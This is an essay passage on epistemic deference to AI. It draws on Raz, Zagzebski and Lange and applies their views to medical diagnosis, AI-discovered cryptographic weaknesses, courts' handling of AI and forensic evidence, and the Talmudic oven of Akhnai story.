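The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a similar argument about political authority. Two people who can't settle a dispute take it to an arbitrator, who weighs the reasons on each side and rules. Raz thought the ruling *preempts* those reasons, meaning that the parties should not weigh them against the ruling, because the arbitrator has already considered them and they would be counted twice. On his view, an authority is normally justified when people act more in line with the reasons that apply to them by following it than by deciding for themselves.

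Linda Zagzebski extended this to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). According to her preemption thesis, an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my own reasons for and against the claim, rather than adding to them. She justifies this on the grounds that I am more likely to reach the truth this way than by working the question out myself. The philosopher Benjamin Lange calls this the track-record argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). The example of the doctor who overrode the system half the time supports the argument, since her compromise left ten more patients with a wrong diagnosis than full deference would have.

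Preemption still allows people to reject obvious mistakes. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones with the example of adding up a long column of numbers. If all the numbers are whole and the total is a fraction, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum. But a total that is off by thousands may look normal. A follower of Raz can let a doctor reject a diagnosis of pregnancy in a male patient and still tell her not to re-argue ordinary cases.

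The argument for deferring to legal authority only partly carries over to belief. A law can deserve obedience even when a citizen knows of a better one, because everyone benefits from following the same rule. Sharing a false diagnosis has no such benefit, so the case for letting an authority's judgment replace one's own depends almost entirely on the authority's accuracy.

### Whether an AI can be an authority

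The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems could count as *artificial epistemic authorities*. On his account, a system qualifies if it is better placed to provide reliable knowledge, even if it has no beliefs and does not intend to tell anyone anything. Lange adopts the idea and uses the term "AI preemptionism" for Zagzebski's thesis as applied to such systems.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that no AI system has genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions, and rejects the claim that people would have a duty to rely on it. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on how philosophers should treat AI as a source, notes that testimony is usually defined as requiring an intention to communicate, which present AIs probably lack. These objections matter more for deciding whom to blame for a bad diagnosis than for accuracy. A thermometer is not an expert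 on fever, but a nurse who corrects its readings by touching the patient's forehead will usually make them less accurate.

### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange accepts that AI can be an authority but rejects preemption, which asks people to set aside their own reasons. He worries that a system with an excellent record will start to look infallible. Users may then assume that it has already considered everything they know, even though it has never seen some of it. He also worries about communities that trust a bad source. People can catch a human authority contradicting himself or breaking the rules of his profession, but Lange thinks an AI gives few such signs, especially if it also shapes what its users read. Finally, an AI may offer no reasons to replace the ones people set aside, so the doctor would have a diagnosis without knowing what it is based on.

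The objection that AI doesn't give reasons applies best to systems that read a scan and return a label. Language models can usually write out an argument, and in mathematics they can supply a formal proof. The other two worries apply more widely, but they concern how people are likely to behave around a reliable system, and they don't show that overriding it would make anyone more accurate.

In Lange's alternative, an AI's output is one reason among others, to be combined with whatever else the user knows. He turns this into a rule. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference in any of four situations:

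1. The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A defender of preemption could accept most of this list. A system is not an authority on questions outside its field, and repeated errors are evidence against its being an authority even within that field. When two equally good authorities disagree, neither can simply replace the other. The main disagreement is therefore about the user's own reasons.

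### Does weighing keep the gain in accuracy?

Take the idea of weighing literally and apply it to the doctor. Being right 80% of the time means odds of 4 to 1, and being right 60% of the time means odds of 1.5 to 1. If their mistakes are unrelated and each answer is equally likely beforehand, she can combine the two opinions by multiplying the odds when they agree and dividing them when they don't:

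- When they agree, the odds that they are right are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or about 86%.
- When they disagree, the odds that the system is right are 4 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.7 to 1, or about 73%.

So she sides with the system every time and gets 80 patients right, as she would under preemption. Her own opinion never changes the diagnosis, but she can use it to judge how much to trust the diagnosis. If she can order another test for only some patients, she should give it to the 44 on whom she and the system disagree. A doctor who discarded her own view would be 80% confident in every diagnosis and would not know which patients the extra test would help most. Raz's point about counting reasons twice is therefore only partly right here, because a doctor who reads an X-ray that the system has already read may still catch a mistake.

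This works only if she weighs her own opinion correctly. Suppose she thinks she is right 85% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. She then gives her own opinion odds of about 5.7 to 1, higher than the system's 4 to 1, so she overrides the system whenever they disagree and falls back to 60 correct diagnoses. Preemption protects her from this error better than weighing does, because she needs to know only that the system is more reliable than she is, not by how much.

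Lange's fourth exception has the same weakness. Suppose the doctor believes she has noticed something the system missed in 30 of the 100 patients, and goes with her own diagnosis for them. If she really has, she might be right about 24 of the 30 and the system about only 18, which raises the total from 80 to 86. If what she noticed is irrelevant, she will be right about her usual 60%, or 18 of the 30, and the system about 24, so the total falls to 74. She follows Lange's rule in both cases and can't easily tell which one she is in.

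Lange suggests a safer option, which is to give the AI the missing information and ask again. If the AI's diagnosis changes once the patient's drug history is included, the doctor has found a real broken-leg case. If it doesn't, she has one less good reason to overrule the system. A hospital could also record every override and what the patient turned out to have. After a few hundred, it would know whether its doctors resemble the one who reached 86 or the one who fell to 74. Lange's rule seems better than strict preemption for a hospital that has such a record. Otherwise, I expect preemption to save more patients wherever the system is much more reliable than the doctor, because so few of the doctor's exceptions can be right.

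### Microsoft's diagnostic study

In medicine, AI's lead can be very large. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, which was published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate what to do next, taking into account what each test costs. They commit to a diagnosis once they are confident enough.

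The company tested the system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on more typical cases from American emergency departments. Park (2026), in *Better than a Doctor*, a Korean news report, gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| **Very hard, from the journal** | 83% | 36% with textbooks and internet search, 22% without |
| **Emergency department** | 80% | 47% |

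If the doctors' mistakes were unrelated to the system's, then in every 100 very hard cases a doctor with reference materials would correctly diagnose about 6 of the 17 that the system missed. The system would correctly diagnose about 53 that the doctor missed. A doctor who always chose her own answer over the system's would therefore lose about nine correct diagnoses for each one she gained, or between four and five in the emergency cases. These estimates are rough, because separate accuracy figures for doctors and the system don't show how often both miss the same case, or whether a doctor could spot the system's mistakes.

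The study also compared the system with primary care doctors and general physicians working alone, whereas specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, according to Sizov (2026) in *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors in Diagnosing Complex Cases*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch. The results therefore give a general physician good reason to defer to the system when she has a baffling case and no specialist to ask. They are much weaker evidence that a team of specialists should defer. If the team is about as reliable as the system, a disagreement between them is a conflict between authorities, and no one should defer automatically.

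Sizov also reports that much of the gain came from stronger underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. OpenAI has since released more capable models, so the published figures may understate what such a system could do now.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Every answer in the simulation had a complete case file behind it, but a real patient may forget a symptom or refuse a test. A correct diagnosis also helps only if there is a treatment. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients, which should show how much of the system's advantage remains in practice. Doctors who come to rely on the system may also lose the skill they would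 need to catch its mistakes.

### Two discoveries in cryptography

Most people can never judge the cryptography that protects their bank accounts and messages, so they have to defer to someone. In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in two parts of this cryptography, and the public had far better grounds for trust in one case than in the other.

On 30 November Anthropic published results by a Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. The papers came with machine-checked proofs. Two weeks earlier the company had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the day of publication.

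The main result is a new quantum attack on lattice systems. The number of operations it needs grows much more slowly with the size of one component than cryptographers had expected. But the current American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep that component at a fixed size and gain security by using more such components. Against the weakest versions of the standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Known attacks need far fewer and are still far out of reach. CIRG expects the new attack to improve, and recommends continuing the switch to these standards because a quantum computer could break the older methods far more easily.

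Others could check the results themselves. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Keegan Ryan (2026) also concluded that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December NIST (2026), the agency that sets the American standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in those standards. A bank manager who has never heard of a lattice still has to take someone's word for this, but the people she relies on have seen the evidence, and any of their rivals can point out a mistake.

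Even here the panel had to trust one claim by Anthropic, that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. No proof checker can confirm that a search was thorough, so CIRG asked AI companies to share what they try, which systems resist and how much effort they put in. The panel also used AI models to help optimise the new attack and estimate the computing resources it would need.

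The second discovery concerns cryptography already in use, and almost everything about it is secret. On 2 December three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of this cryptography. The agencies, which had consulted "with these technology companies", saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate statement the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

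Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's newer standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the claim. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid, and that the lattice results were "not in the same ballpark". But he also said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The endorsements look numerous, but an outsider can't tell how many endorsers checked the mathematics and how many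 repeated what they had heard. The best evidence is that two rival companies reported weaknesses separately, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones.

An outsider can't use Lange's exceptions either, because without knowing the algorithm or the method, nobody can tell whether the models were working in a field where they are reliable or whether they missed something. Experts have had to guess, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of their guesses. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says it was briefed, advises people to assume that both of the main methods protecting today's web are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers from the NSA's guidance that there may be an attack on one of them that needs no quantum computer. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading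 too much into the warnings.

There is a good argument for secrecy, since a published method could help attackers before anyone has replaced the weak systems. But secrecy rules out the simplest public test, which is to let other people run the attack. A cryptographer's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), written in July about earlier discoveries, points out that some attacks are extremely easy to verify. An attack on a weakened version of a signature scheme called HAWK ran in a few hours, and anyone with the code could see that it recovered secret keys and signed any message they chose. The companies could in principle publish a forged signature without the code, but that would reveal which system is weak, and a real weakness may take too much computation to exploit in a demonstration.

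Most organisations can follow the official advice without settling any of this, because switching to the newer standards was already a good idea, but they can't judge how fast to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own deadline forward to the first half of 2027, while Britain still asks for its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade costs more and can take important systems down.

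He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST speak for it in public. That seems right, and the lattice results show it is practical, since outside experts studied them privately for two weeks before publication. A similar panel could examine the secret findings and say publicly how urgent the switch is without revealing the method. The NSA is badly placed to do this alone because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, which gives it reasons to keep a weakness secret. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the agency has already halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules that would give it a "first look" at future findings. Under such rules, outside cryptographers might see the next discovery only after the NSA had decided what to release.

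## The case for leaving the decision to courts

The fourth view is that some decisions belong to the body with the power to make them, and that a source doesn't gain a share of that power by being more accurate. Courts are the clearest example. A judge who thinks an AI is probably right about an old murder still needs a legal power to reopen the case, whereas a doctor can accept an AI's diagnosis simply because it is probably right.

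### Why accuracy doesn't earn a vote

A court's judgment binds the people in a case because the court has jurisdiction, meaning legal power over that kind of dispute, and because it followed a fair procedure. Each side knew what the other claimed, saw the evidence and had a chance to answer it before a judge or jury with no stake in the result. A law professor who understands the case better than the judge can't overturn her ruling, and on this view an AI can't either.

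People who go to court often disagree about which source to believe, so under a rule that the most accurate source wins, they would still argue about which source that is. The loser could start again by running the evidence through a newer model. Leaving the decision to a court is more practical because people can agree on which court has jurisdiction without agreeing on who is right, and that allows the court to end the argument.

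It is also hard to show that an AI is more accurate than a court. Microsoft could score its diagnostic system because each of the 304 cases came with a known diagnosis. But in most criminal cases, the record of who committed the crime is the verdict itself, so an AI that disagreed with a mistaken jury would look wrong. Some legal questions, such as whether a burglar deserves three years in prison or five, have no independent answer.

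Finality is the principle that a decided case can be reopened only on narrow grounds. It lets the winner get on with life and spares witnesses from testifying again. It can also protect accuracy, because a second trial 20 years later relies on faded memories and whatever exhibits have survived. The law professor Paul Bator argued in 1963 that no procedure can rule out mistakes, so if the mere possibility of a mistake were enough to reopen a case, no case would ever close.

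Precedent is the practice of following earlier rulings on the same point of law. By following it, courts treat similar people alike and let them plan. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important to settle a legal rule than to settle it correctly, since the legislature can change a bad one. Even a doubtful rule about contracts can become worth keeping once thousands of people have signed contracts that rely on it. Mathematics has no equivalent, because a false theorem stays false however many people build on it.

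### Hair evidence and the people it convicted

This argument is much weaker when the settled matter is a fact, such as whose hair police found at a crime scene. DNA testing has given courts an independent answer in some of these cases. By April 2015 it had helped overturn 329 wrongful convictions in the United States, 74 of which involved faulty hair evidence, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a joint announcement with the FBI and others. These figures can't give an error rate for trials in general, because most crimes leave no DNA to test.

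Santae Tribble, one of those cleared, was convicted by a Washington jury of killing a taxi driver in 1978. An FBI examiner testified that a hair from a stocking mask matched Tribble's under the microscope. The prosecutor told the jury there was perhaps one chance in 10 million that it came from someone else. In 2012, DNA tests showed that none of the 13 hairs from the stocking was his, and that one came from a dog.

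By then, scientists had criticised this kind of evidence. In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently link evidence to a particular person or source. The committee called the courts "utterly ineffective" in dealing with the problem. Precedent was part of the reason, because once appeal courts had accepted hair comparison, trial judges could admit it without asking anyone to show that it worked.

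The exonerations of Tribble and two other men led the FBI to review its examiners' old testimony. The FBI identified nearly 3,000 cases and had reviewed about 500 by March 2015. In 268 of them, an examiner's trial testimony had helped the prosecution, and in 257 of those (96%) it included erroneous statements. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in court or in laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the review found errors in 33 of their cases. Nine of the 35 had already been executed.

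Wisconsin Watch (2017) describes the main kinds of error. Some examiners stated or implied that a hair could have come only from the defendant, although hairs are not that distinctive. Others gave odds that no data supported. Neither mistake shows that the defendant was innocent, and many of the 257 may well have been guilty. But cross-examination and appeals are supposed to catch such overstatements, and for decades they mostly didn't.

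### Innocence as a reason to reopen a case

In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a prisoner can do with new evidence of innocence. A Texas jury had sentenced Leonel Herrera to death in 1982 for shooting a police officer. Ten years later he produced sworn statements that his late brother was the killer. Texas allowed only 30 days to seek a new trial based on new evidence.

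The Court ruled against Herrera by six votes to three. It held that federal courts review whether a state trial violated the Constitution, and that new evidence of innocence is not by itself a ground for relief. The majority assumed, without deciding, that a truly persuasive showing of innocence would make an execution unconstitutional if the state offered no way to raise it. It thought his evidence fell far short of that, and noted that he could still ask the governor for mercy. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in dissent that executing someone who can show he is innocent "comes perilously close to simple murder." Texas executed Herrera four months after the ruling.

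Herrera's evidence was weak because it came late and implicated a man who had died. The outcome of his case is therefore easier to defend than the rule, which would also apply to a prisoner with much better evidence.

Texas later made an exception for science. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 344* passed the state's Senate by 28 votes to 3 and its House by 143 to 0, and took effect in September 2013. It allows a court to grant relief if three things are true:

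- The scientific evidence is available now, and the defence could not have found it with reasonable diligence by the time of the trial.
- A court would admit the evidence today.
- The person would probably not have been convicted if the jury had heard it.

Texas prosecutors argued early on that the law required a generally accepted scientific breakthrough and did not cover an expert who had simply changed her mind. Judge Cathy Cochran rejected that argument in a concurring opinion in *Ex parte Neal Hampton Robbins* (2014), a case about a medical examiner who no longer stood by her finding that a child had been killed. The current wording, reproduced in FindLaw's *Procedure related to certain scientific evidence*, requires courts to consider whether the expert's own knowledge has changed.

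The results have disappointed many of the law's supporters. The Texas Defender Service, which represents prisoners facing execution, reviewed 74 cases filed in the law's first ten years. Only 20% of the applicants won relief, as Soberanes reports in *Texas Defender Service Report Reveals Flaws in State's Junk Science Law*. By August 2024, nobody on death row had won a new trial under the law, according to Undark's *In Texas, 'Junk Science Law' Is Not Keeping up With Science* (2024).

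A 20% success rate doesn't prove that the law is failing, because nobody knows how many of the 74 deserved to win. The reasons for refusal are more troubling. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the court turned down at least 38% on what the Defender Service counts as procedural grounds. One such ground is that the prisoner could have found the evidence in time for an earlier appeal, and he can lose on it even if the science used to convict him was worthless.

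### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

In the hair cases, courts trusted human experts too much and then made the experts' errors hard to correct. British courts made a similar mistake with a computer. From 1999 the Post Office required subpostmasters, who ran its branches, to use Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster cover it and often prosecuted. More than 900 people were convicted, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

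English prosecutors who relied on computer records once had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission had called it impractical. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

Subpostmasters found that evidence nearly impossible to get, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, told her jury in 2010 that she had taken nothing and that the system must be wrong. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more data. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

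The presumption also did not account for precision, the share of a system's alarms that are real. Suppose a system keeps correct accounts at 9,950 of 10,000 branches in a year and shows a false shortfall at the other 50, while 20 subpostmasters at the branches with correct accounts steal. The system is right about 99.5% of branches, but 50 of the 70 people it implicates are innocent.

The faults were not exposed until 555 claimants brought a civil case. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He described the Post Office's insistence that the system was sound as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat." The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In May 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute, because dealing with them one at a time would have taken years.

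The presumption was only one cause. The Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew, and in 2013 one of its own lawyers warned it that its main expert witness had kept known bugs from the courts. Defenders of courts can also point out that a court eventually found the truth, after it forced the Post Office and Fujitsu to hand over documents and heard independent experts. That is a strong argument for letting courts decide, but it also means that a court's power to decide does little to help a defendant who can't inspect the machine.

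### How AI evidence gets into an American court

Before a jury in an American federal court hears an expert witness, the judge checks the testimony under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The testimony has to help the jury, rest on enough facts, and come from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably to the case. An expert who used AI to reach a conclusion has to meet the same test.

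Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when there is no expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rule changes for the federal courts, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to pass the Rule 702 test if the same evidence from a human witness would. The published text, reproduced in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, exempted "simple scientific instruments".

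The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. WLF (2026), a legal group, pointed out that the term, taken literally, includes any computer printout. A few commenters saw no problem yet to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts. Others disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

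The committee redrafted the rule in response. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. In its notes, the committee advises courts to exclude a result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but an expert can overcome this with good validation studies. This is a sensible compromise between requiring understanding and deferring to reliable sources.

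On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to put the new version forward and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. The committee above it agreed in June to leave the rule for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is moving faster and is drafting its own rules for civil cases (Wilbur 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

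In October 2026 Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposed instead that courts treat statements by AI as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone repeats in court to prove it is true. As Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) explains, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the testimony would be hearsay. Courts generally exclude hearsay, but with many exceptions, and Bellin would use those exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit.

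The Advisory Committee had already doubted that hearsay law fits AI, because the cure for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That objection is weaker than it looks, because courts already admit some hearsay from people who can't testify, including the dead, when there are other reasons to trust it. The harder problem for Bellin is that those exceptions developed around human motives. Courts trust what patients tell their doctors, for example, partly because patients want proper treatment, which is no reason to trust a language model. His proposal would probably be good at keeping out the officer's chatbot, but a court considering a serious AI analysis would still need something like the Rule 702 test.

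### One flagged conviction

An invented case shows how these rules fit together. In 1994 a Texas jury convicted a man of murder. An examiner had testified that a hair on the victim's coat matched the defendant's, and that only one person in 10,000 had hair like it. A shop assistant also identified him. In 2026 his sister gives the trial transcript to an AI, which correctly reports that no study supported the figure of one in 10,000.

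1. **Filing.** The man or his lawyer has to put the claim before a court. He has no constitutional right to a free lawyer at this stage. Any lawyer he finds will need to check the AI's references, because courts have caught many lawyers citing cases that AI had made up.
2. **Newness.** He has to show that the defence could not reasonably have found the evidence by 1994. The 2009 report and the FBI review help, because they changed what experts accept about hair. But if he had already filed an application in 2017, both would have been available then, and the court could refuse to hear him again. The AI's report is new, but the science in it isn't.
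3. **Admissibility.** The AI's report might not be admissible alone. The simplest solution is for a statistician to check the claim and testify to her own conclusion. The reliability of the AI then hardly matters.
4. **Effect on the verdict.** The court has to find that, without the false figure, the jury would probably not have convicted him. If the judges believe the shop assistant, he loses.
5. **Remedy.** The state's highest criminal court makes the final decision. If he wins, he gets a new trial, and prosecutors can choose to try him again with evidence that is 32 years old.

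A judge could therefore agree with everything in the AI's report and still reject the application. Some of these rejections would be reasonable, because a real error in the evidence may not have affected the verdict, just as a counterexample to a lemma may not affect the theorem.

The newness requirement is harder to defend. It gives defence lawyers a reason to look for errors before the trial, when correcting them takes the least effort. But it works against the corrections that are easiest to verify. If the examiner had divided two numbers wrongly, anyone could confirm the mistake in a minute, so a court could say that the defence should have noticed it in 1994. AI may also make the requirement harsher for people convicted from now on. Once a cheap program can search a transcript for mistakes, a court can say that almost any mistake was discoverable at the time.

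A legislature could fix this without giving AI any power over verdicts. It could drop the newness requirement when a qualified person has confirmed the error, and keep the requirement that the error probably changed the result. Courts would have more applications to read, but they would still make every decision.

### Judges who use AI themselves

*AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) describes how Terrence Berg, a federal judge in Michigan, caught an AI's mistake in *U.S. v. Smith*. The government had supplied an AI-generated transcript of a police interview. In the transcript, the defendant says, "But I need to have an attorney here." Berg listened to the recording and heard the defendant ask, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

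The difference matters because the Supreme Court held in *Davis v. United States* (1994) that police may continue questioning a suspect unless he clearly asks for a lawyer. Patrice thinks that rule is a worse mistake than the one in the transcript. The AI's error would have helped this defendant, but the same kind of error could turn another suspect's demand for a lawyer into a question. Judge Berg could catch the AI's error because he had the original, as Kerr did with his two trial transcripts.

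Other judges have let AI errors through. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained false quotations or facts after lawyers in the cases objected. Neals later said that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity. Neither order had gone through the judge's usual checks.

Courts are now trying to manage this use rather than ban it. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) reports that three judges who spoke at a legal software company's conference regarded human judgment and final accountability as non-negotiable. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes that the judiciary run its own secure system for testing leading models. On 24 November, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a permanent 18-member committee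 on AI.

In December, the law professor Lawrence Lessig discussed the rise of AI-written judicial opinions in his essay *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026). It follows *Against AI-shaming* (2026), in which Lessig, who does not use AI to write, criticised people who shame those who do. In a passage reproduced in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (Willison, 2026), he points out that important people constantly have others write for them and that everyone accepts it. He argues that anyone who shames ordinary people for using AI should also shame the powerful for using staff.

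That argument applies naturally to judges, since law clerks draft many of the opinions that American judges sign. If a judge can adopt a clerk's draft after checking it and agreeing with it, it's hard to see why an AI's draft should be different in principle. Mukherjee and Chakrabarty (2026), in *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write*, worry about how AI drafting affects lawyers, whose training is meant to teach them to think like lawyers. Judges who find the flaws in an argument by writing it out would lose that check if they started from a finished draft.

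Another difference is scale. A clerk's blind spot affects one judge, but thousands of judges may use the same model. If a trial judge and the three judges who hear the appeal all rely on it, they may all miss the same mistake. The appeal would then be a much weaker check than it seems, and the mistake could become a precedent that other courts have to follow.

### Due process

Due process is the constitutional guarantee that the government will not take away someone's life, liberty or property without fair procedures. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied it to COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A judge had considered Eric Loomis's COMPAS score before sending him to prison. The company that made the program kept its formula secret, so Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score. The court allowed judges to use such scores as long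 as they received written warnings about the scores' limits and did not let the scores determine the sentence.

That compromise is weak because a judge who reads the warning learns that the score may be wrong, but the defendant gets no help in showing that it *is* wrong. The subpostmasters faced the same difficulty. It is better to disclose a secret formula, or at least to let the defendant's expert test the program.

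Some objections would remain even if every program were open. Nathalie Smuha argues that good judging requires certain human virtues as well as knowledge of the law, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026). Her argument is most convincing for decisions such as sentencing, where a defendant may reasonably want to face someone who can understand what prison would mean, and much less convincing when the question is whether two hairs came from the same head.

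Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) describes a paper, co-written by an appeals court judge, that proposes a way to identify where courts could use high-performing models without violating due process. Supporters of AI point out that the current legal system is unfair to people who can't pay for it. In *Can AI Make Justice More Just?* (2026), Benjamin Alarie, a law professor who co-founded a legal AI company, discusses with Tews how AI could make it more accessible.

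Lawyers can violate due process by trusting AI too much. Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026) gives Jenia Turner's example of a prosecutor who has AI search thousands of files for evidence that would help the defendant. If the AI misses it and nobody else checks the files, an innocent person may go to prison. Turner surveyed prosecutors and defence lawyers and found that they use AI cautiously, mostly for low-risk tasks or where a person can review the results.

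These objections are much stronger against using AI to convict someone than against using it to question a conviction. Due process protects people from the government, and a prisoner who brings an AI's finding to court does not weaken that protection. So it would be reasonable to let a prisoner use such a finding to obtain a hearing on weaker proof than a prosecutor would need to put AI evidence before a jury. The redrafted Rule 707 would apply the same test to both.

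## The case for leaving the decision to religious authorities

Many believers hold that God gave their religious authorities the power to decide, so an AI's greater accuracy gives them even less reason than it gives people in court to let the AI decide. In a famous Jewish story, a group of rabbis overrules even God.

### The oven of Akhnai

The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, describes a dispute over a clay oven that someone had cut into sections and put back together with sand between them. Under biblical purity law, only a whole oven can become ritually unclean. Rabbi Eliezer thought this oven counted as broken, but the other rabbis thought it counted as whole.

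When Eliezer's arguments failed to persuade the other scholars, he called for signs. A carob tree leapt from its place, a stream ran backwards, and the walls of the study house began to fall. Rabbi Joshua rebuked the walls for interfering in a debate among scholars. In the translation in COJS's *Babylonian Talmud Bava Mezia 59a-b*, the walls stopped falling in honour of Joshua but stayed leaning in honour of Eliezer. Then a voice from heaven announced that the law agreed with Eliezer in all matters. Joshua stood and answered with a phrase from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." A later scholar, Rabbi Jeremiah, explained that God had already given the Torah at Mount Sinai, and that the Torah tells judges to follow the majority.

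In the ending, which Patheos' *Why God Never Argues with Rabbis* lightly paraphrases, the prophet Elijah recalls that God laughed with joy and said, "My sons have defeated Me." The rabbis burned everything Eliezer had declared clean and voted to excommunicate him.

Nobody in the story doubts the heavenly voice. The rabbis had the best possible evidence of what God thought, and they still held that he had given them the job of deciding. Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai* similarly says that God gave the Jews the Torah along with the authority to interpret it. On this reasoning, an AI certainly has no more of a vote than the voice did, which was none.

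Many believers find this hard to accept. In *The Oven of Akhnai*, a question sent to the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, a religious student asks how the rabbis could ignore a heavenly voice that had told them what to do. One practical answer, which is also an argument for courts, is that people who let such voices change the law would have to argue about which ones were real.

But people sometimes conclude more from the story than it supports. The rabbis disagreed about a legal category, and nobody disputed how the owner had built the oven. If a potter had shown them that the oven had never been cut, the verse Joshua quoted would have given them no reason to ignore him.

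Joshua himself once lost a dispute about facts. In ancient Judaea, each month began when witnesses told the court they had seen the new moon. The Mishnah, the law code on which the Talmud comments, describes two witnesses whose report looked false because nobody could see the moon the following night. Rabban Gamaliel, the head of the court, accepted their word anyway. Joshua agreed with a colleague who thought they had lied, so by his count the Day of Atonement fell a day later. Gamaliel ordered Joshua to visit him on that later day carrying his staff and money, as if it were an ordinary weekday, and Joshua went. The rabbis justified this by reading Leviticus to mean that a festival falls on the day the court proclaims, even if the court is wrong.

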